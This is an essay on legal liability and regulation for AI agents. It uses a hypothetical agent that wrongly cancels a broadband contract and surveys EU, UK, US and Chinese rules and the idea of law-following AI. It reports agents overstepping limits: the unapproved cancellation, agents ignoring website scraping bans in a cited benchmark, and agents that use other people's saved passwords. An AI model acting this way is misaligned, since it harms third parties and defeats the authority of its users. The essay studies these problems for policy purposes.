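If legislators or judges adopted it, they would need to decide whether an AI agent is more like an employee or an independent contractor. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence but not for independent contractors'. A householder who hires a self-employed broker to find a cheaper contract is not usually liable if the broker carelessly cuts off the flatmate. It would be odd to make the same householder pay because the broker was software, especially when the software company controls how the agent works. The comparison with an employee suits the letting agency much better, because the agency uses the agent in its business, profits from it and can insure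 against its mistakes.

According to *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), the taskforce's final statement says more about employers' liability and duties that an organisation cannot pass on to someone else. In English law, a hospital can remain responsible for a patient's care when an outside contractor provides it. If the hospital gave part of that care to an AI agent, a patient could rely on the same duty without claiming that the software was an employee. Few organisations owe duties of this kind, and a letting agency arranging broadband almost certainly doesn't.

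A court can sometimes treat an AI's output as the company's own. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries in its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Heaton reports that the court rejected this argument and called the false claims "the defendant's own statements".

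That reasoning works well for an output that a company publishes. Google had also built the AI, run it and shown the results to users, so the judges did not have to decide which company in a supply chain was responsible. In the letting agency's case, a court could treat the cancellation as the agency's own act, since the agency chose to use an AI agent for the job. It would be much harder to treat it as the act of the model developer, which did not know the contract existed.

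### Liability for a defective product

Under product liability, the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EU has had rules like this since 1985. A new Product Liability Directive replaces them for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on its maker's servers. The broadband agent is therefore a product, and its provider is the manufacturer. The model developer and the tool supplier can each be liable too if a component it made was defective. The householder is not liable under the directive, and neither is the letting agency unless it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside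 commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the flatmate has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the flatmate has shown that they are likely. The provider can try to rebut each presumption. It cannot use its terms and conditions to exclude liability to the victim.

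The flatmate has a real claim for the photos, because the directive covers the destruction of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. The old company deleted the files, not the agent, but a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else also contributed to the damage. Still, the flatmate may not receive much. If a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss to compensate. Otherwise, the flatmate can claim the cost of recovering the files, but most of the value of family photos is sentimental, and national law determines whether the flatmate can claim for that.

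The £600 is not recoverable. The directive compensates financial losses that result from damage it covers, such as wages lost because of an injury, but this loss came from the missing connection. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

These exclusions matter a great deal for agents, which mostly handle money, messages and records. A garden centre whose agent deletes its stock database has no claim, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive also doesn't cover the lost chance of a job when a recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant. It works best for accidents such as a burn caused by an agent controlling a greenhouse boiler, which product law would already have covered in 1985.

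It also isn't clear what makes an agent defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI products are hard to judge by this test because they show "behavior" instead of the static conditions of traditional products (Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026)). The law has a standard of care for judging a person's behaviour, but none for a product's. A brake that fails once in 10,000 uses is plainly defective, but it is harder to say the same of an agent that misreads one date in 10,000, because the householder may make that mistake more often.

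The directive partly answers this. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This helps the victim of an agent whose behaviour changed over six months more than it helps the flatmate, whose agent did not change but made a rare mistake about a contract. The provider could argue that the mistake is a matter of quality, not safety, although the lost photos weaken that argument.

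For product liability, the UK still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was written for tangible goods. In *Product liability*, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes covering software and AI systems, however they are supplied, and compensating people for destroyed or corrupted data. It also proposes a presumption of defect that defendants could rebut, and a way to share risk when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, so British victims can't use any of this yet. In the US, whether software counts as a product varies by state. Duffourc cites an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another.

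### When naming a responsible firm is not enough

Even if a regulator announces that firms are responsible for their agents, the flatmate still has to prove what happened, and the flatmate saw only a dead connection. The agent provider may know which date the agent chose, the tool supplier may know what its tool returned, and the model developer may have replaced the model since. Without a record of the exchange, it may be impossible to tell whether the model misread the dates or the tool swapped them.

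The British regulators concede much of this. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, they say that autonomy, opaque exchanges between agents and errors that spread from one agent to another "may make it harder to establish responsibility". In April they added that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

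If several companies are liable for the same loss, a victim can generally recover all of it from any one of them under both English negligence law and the EU directive, and the companies then divide the loss among themselves. But the flatmate must first prove a case against at least one company, and each can plausibly blame another.

The model developer is the hardest party to hold liable. The householder has a contract with the agent's provider, and the provider has one with the developer, but the flatmate has no contract with the provider or the developer. Even when the provider compensates a customer, the developer's terms may stop the provider from recovering the money from the developer. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability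 on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) also concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

The regulators respond by giving each company its own job. In the DRCF's March paper, model providers monitor their models and maintain emergency controls, system providers adapt those controls to the product, and deployers oversee the agent while it works. A company that neglected its job then can't excuse itself by pointing to someone else's mistake. In the flatmate's case, the agent provider should have adapted the controls to require approval before cancelling a service, whatever the tool returned.

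They also want companies to keep better evidence. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits applied. Such logs would settle many disputes about who gave an instruction, but they would not necessarily explain why the model chose one date over the other. The ICO has opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code. It also admits that current methods of training foundation models make compliance with data protection law technically difficult, and has raised this with the government.

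This reply is convincing about enforcement. A regulator can demand documents and penalise a provider for lacking an approval step or logs, without establishing which date caused the confusion. But the flatmate has no such powers, and a fine would not pay back the £600. Customers whom a business has treated unlawfully can get compensation under consumer law, but the customer in the original case is the householder, who has a cheaper contract and may have lost nothing.

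## Whether to reinterpret old rules or write new ones

A legislature could help the flatmate by passing a law on AI agents or by adding a few words to the general law on defective products. Supporters of technology-neutral law prefer the second option because they want rules about conduct and harm that apply whatever tool someone used. Their critics think agents differ enough from earlier software to need their own rules.

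### The argument over technology-neutral law

The first argument for technology-neutral rules is that the flatmate loses the same £600 whether an AI agent, a simple script or a careless human broker cancelled the contract. Nannini and colleagues argue that EU legislators left the word "agent" out of the AI Act so that they would not have to keep updating a definition. A provider's duties depend on the field the agent is used in, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs comes under the Act's strictest duties, while one with the same design that summarises meeting notes only has to meet the transparency rules.

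Critics who accept all this can still object that some neutral duties fall on the wrong person or apply at the wrong time. The householder who lets an agent choose a nanny has no duty to oversee it, and nobody else can. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the AI Act's data rules assume a finite dataset that the provider can check before release, whereas an agent keeps collecting personal data as it works. They also point out that only model providers have to address malicious misuse, while the company that turns the model into an agent just has general cybersecurity duties.

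The harm can also depend on the technology. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale. One shopper who leaves an olive tree in an online basket overnight does the garden centre no harm, but forty agents doing the same can tie up its whole stock. EU legislators have accepted this kind of argument before. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations on the AI Act.

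Supporters of neutrality have a stronger argument when they say that "agent" has no stable meaning. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, which would exclude many products now on sale. In China, ByteDance's Doubao app and Alibaba's Qwen used the word for customised characters that people could chat with. Both companies announced that they would close these "agents" in July 2026, when rules on humanlike AI took effect, according to *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (China Money Network, 2026). *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that some users objected to losing a long-term companion. The rules exclude workplace assistants, so they covered these characters but left out much of the software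 that acts for people at work.

Even "AI" is no longer a safe term. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" instead.

Legislators can define a disputed word for a single law, but if the law's duties are expensive, companies will design or describe their products to fall outside the definition. For example, the provider of the broadband agent could add one approval prompt and call the product an assistant.

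Another argument for neutrality is that broad duties already apply to agents, as the British regulators insist. But firms also need to know in advance what they must do to comply. The provider of a recruitment agent may want to know whether holding rejections overnight makes human oversight "effective". Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since discussed agents in its transparency guidelines, but those do not bind courts. A large company can pay lawyers for an informed guess and defend it later, while a small one may give up the product or ignore the rule. Exact rules have a drawback too, because a provider can meet a requirement for an approval prompt with one that users click through without reading.

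Rules for a particular technology can become outdated quickly. In spring 2026, Chinese standards officials consulted on security guidelines for "OpenClaw-type" agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). A rule tied to one product may be hard to apply once people switch to another.

But general laws also become outdated. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the AI Act lists attacks that providers of high-risk systems must guard against, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The list does not include prompt injection, which is now one of the main dangers for an agent that reads web pages.

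Some old rules about machines have lasted because their drafters defined what the software does rather than how it works. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute from 1999, covers programs that act without human review, and it fits the broadband agent better than many laws written twenty years later. Legislators could draft new duties the same way, applying them, for example, to any software that ends a contract or deletes records without a person's approval. Such a rule would also cover some very simple programs, so it would need exceptions. But it would not need a definition of "agent", and it could specify who must act and when.

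### Guidance, standards, amendments and separate laws

Whichever wording legislators prefer, somebody has to put it into force. The four usual means differ in speed, binding force and precision.

| | Speed | Binding force | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Often months | Shows how an authority reads the law, but does not bind courts | High if the authority gives tests and examples |
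| Technical standards | Years in the EU | Usually voluntary, though following one can help to prove compliance | Highest |
| Amendment | Seven months for the EU's Digital Omnibus, often longer | Full | High when the fault lies in a few words |
| Separate regime | More than three years for the EU AI Act, about three months for China's rules on humanlike AI | Full if it is a law, little if it is a policy paper | Depends on the definition |

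Guidance can show a provider what to change before an accident happens. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages on agents in February 2026 and adopted a "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting individuals all at the same time. The broadband agent does all three when it reads a comparison site, searches an inbox and cancels a contract that a flatmate depends on. Its provider can therefore see that it should add an approval step or remove one of the three abilities. But a court could reject the test, and an authority in another country could choose a different one.

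Harmonised standards give EU providers more security, because a provider that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, but they are late. In October 2025 the bodies shortened the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. By January 2026 only the standard on quality management had been through public consultation, and those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still confidential drafts.

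Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to settle three things about agents:

- how a provider can meet the human-oversight duties when the agent works autonomously
- what good data management means for an agent that gathers personal data continuously and in changing contexts
- how to apply the requirements of accuracy, consistency and robustness to open-ended tasks that have no single right answer

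They want the AI Office to issue guidance for developers of the most capable models. The guidance should explain how far a developer must foresee the agents others will build on its model, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who deals with harm that arises only when several agents interact.

The standards may not resolve all of this. The Future Society, the think tank where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, concluded that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful because the drafters have acknowledged that agents need particular attention, but they note that the most useful catalogues of attacks on agents appeared too late for the current cybersecurity draft. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that industry's large role in writing the standards could weaken them.

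The main US federal project on agents concerns standards. On 17 February 2026, NIST, the federal standards agency, launched a programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). On 9 November it released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December (NIST (2026)).

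Another NIST project adapts the agency's existing catalogue of security controls to AI, which amounts to reinterpreting old rules through a standard. NIST published the concept in August 2025. More than a year later, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists single agents and groups of agents as "proposed use cases". NIST had renamed the project in October to comply with the order on "Super Intelligence".

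NIST's standards are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury expects that such standards may come to influence government purchasing and bank supervision. A company could then need to follow them to win a contract, but that would not give the flatmate a claim against anyone.

An amendment can create such a claim, sometimes quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. But that amendment is best known for postponing the high-risk duties. The Law Commission's proposal on product liability is slower but more useful to victims, since it could give a British flatmate a claim for the lost photos without the law having to define an agent. Parliament would still have to pass a law, and it might not, just as California's legislators let the bill to fix their bot law stall in committee.

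The US House bill on identifying agents would combine legislation with NIST standards, though the standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

### China's measures on agents

China has come closest to treating agents as a separate subject. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued "Implementation Opinions" on agents. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also cited the government's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027, so the Opinions are meant to promote agents as well as restrain them.

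China's 2022 recommender rules put binding duties on the companies that provide recommendations. According to the law firm Han Kun, a company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register it and carry out a security assessment, and no company may use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. It is clear who must meet each of these duties, and an inspector can check whether a company has registered its algorithm.

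The 2026 opinions are much broader but settle far less, since many of their instructions are to "study", "explore" or "improve", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors, and may require registration, testing and recalls there. For office work and entertainment, the authorities will rely more on companies' own assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents. The opinions also call for mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport, and for work on a register of agents with digital identities.

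Some of the follow-up has been fast, leaving outsiders little time to find mistakes. A consultation on security when agents interact ran for only two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

The opinions also encourage industry to write its own rules. Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, released a "self-discipline convention" on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include stronger security and user protection but also faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce. These commitments are so general that the flatmate could hardly sue anyone for breaking them.

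### Agents that obey the law themselves

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", in which developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the principal orders them and would benefit. This is more radical than creating a new duty for companies.

One proposal takes the law on human agents as its model. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, that law developed on the assumption that agents have their own obligation to obey the law. An office assistant told to forge a signature can refuse, partly because the assistant could go to prison. An employer who replaces the assistant with software removes that check. O'Keefe and colleagues would restore it by giving the AI agent its own general obligation to obey the law.

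An agent cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so people would have to do most of the work of making it obey the law. The developer would train the agent to refuse illegal instructions and test whether it does. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before a government entrusts it with power. A household could not run such a test, so it would depend on the developer.

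An agent designed to follow the law would refuse to post fifty fake reviews for a garden centre, and should stop before using a flatmate's saved password. This design would do less to prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads a date and ends a service early may treat its action as lawful.

Current agents are probably far from this standard. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents respect websites' bans on scraping, the automated copying of content, as stated in terms of service and robots.txt files. With neutral instructions, they complied less than 5% of the time. Ignoring such a ban is not always illegal, so the figure measures attention to site owners' wishes better than it measures obedience to law. Still, an agent that pays no attention to a ban can't work out whether it is binding.

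Vague law is a serious obstacle because an agent cannot look up whether its conduct is "reasonable" the way it can look up a speed limit. Even judges disagreed about whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission to access its online shop, and the agent would have had to decide before either court ruled. Many offences also depend on intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* says cannot be straightforwardly applied to AI. Designers could avoid that problem by asking whether the act would be illegal if a person did it knowingly.

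One reply to the vagueness objection is that agents need not follow every law. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online essay, defines law-following as compliance with some defined set of human-made rules. A critic in the essay's discussion answered that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. That is unconvincing when the principal's preference is the problem, as with the owner who wants fake reviews. Someone still has to choose the laws, however. A short list of clear crimes would be workable but would leave out most of the disputes that agents cause in households and offices.

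The laws of different countries also conflict. Suppose one recruitment agent handles applicants in London and Dublin. British law generally lets it reject people without prior human involvement, while EU law usually does not. The agent would need to determine which law governs each applicant, and sometimes two countries will both claim jurisdiction. Researchers can avoid this problem in tests by choosing one country's law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) measures whether agents respect US copyright while doing professional tasks, and labels each image or text as restricted or not. These choices make scoring possible, but they exclude conflicts between countries' laws and cases where it is unclear whether a work is restricted.

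An agent built to obey the law will also obey bad laws. China's opinions call for embedded rules that keep agents lawful, and elsewhere for behaviour that conforms to "mainstream societal values". The technique that makes an agent refuse to send a fraudulent invoice for its user could also make it refuse to send a leaflet that the government dislikes. A defined set of laws for agents to follow could leave out rules against such leaflets, but a government that controls the set could add them.

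O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does not claim that the scholars reached a consensus.

### Testing a rule written for agents

Point 6 of China's opinions was written for AI agents, but it still does badly on the four questions. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know about autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

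The rule's wording covers cancelling a broadband contract more easily than the wording of most older rules does, because the cancellation is plainly a decision by an agent. But it does not make clear which of the three groups the cancellation belongs to.

The text also doesn't specify who must set the boundaries. A regulator could set them, or the agent's provider could do so in a settings menu. A provider would have a commercial reason to leave as much as possible to the agent, or to ask for one broad authorisation when the user signs up.

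Whoever has the duty can meet part of it with a log or a notification, which satisfies the householder's right to know. Ultimate authority over an action the agent has already completed is much harder to provide. It requires either a delay before the action or a way to undo it, and point 6 mentions neither.

Suppose the provider solves all of this, and the householder carefully authorises the agent to manage the household's bills. The agent switches to a cheaper contract and tells the householder, but leaves a week's gap between the old service and the new one. The householder is away on holiday and doesn't mind. The agent has respected its user's authority, but the flatmate still can't work. This can happen because the 2026 opinions, like the 2022 recommender rules, were written mainly to protect the user.
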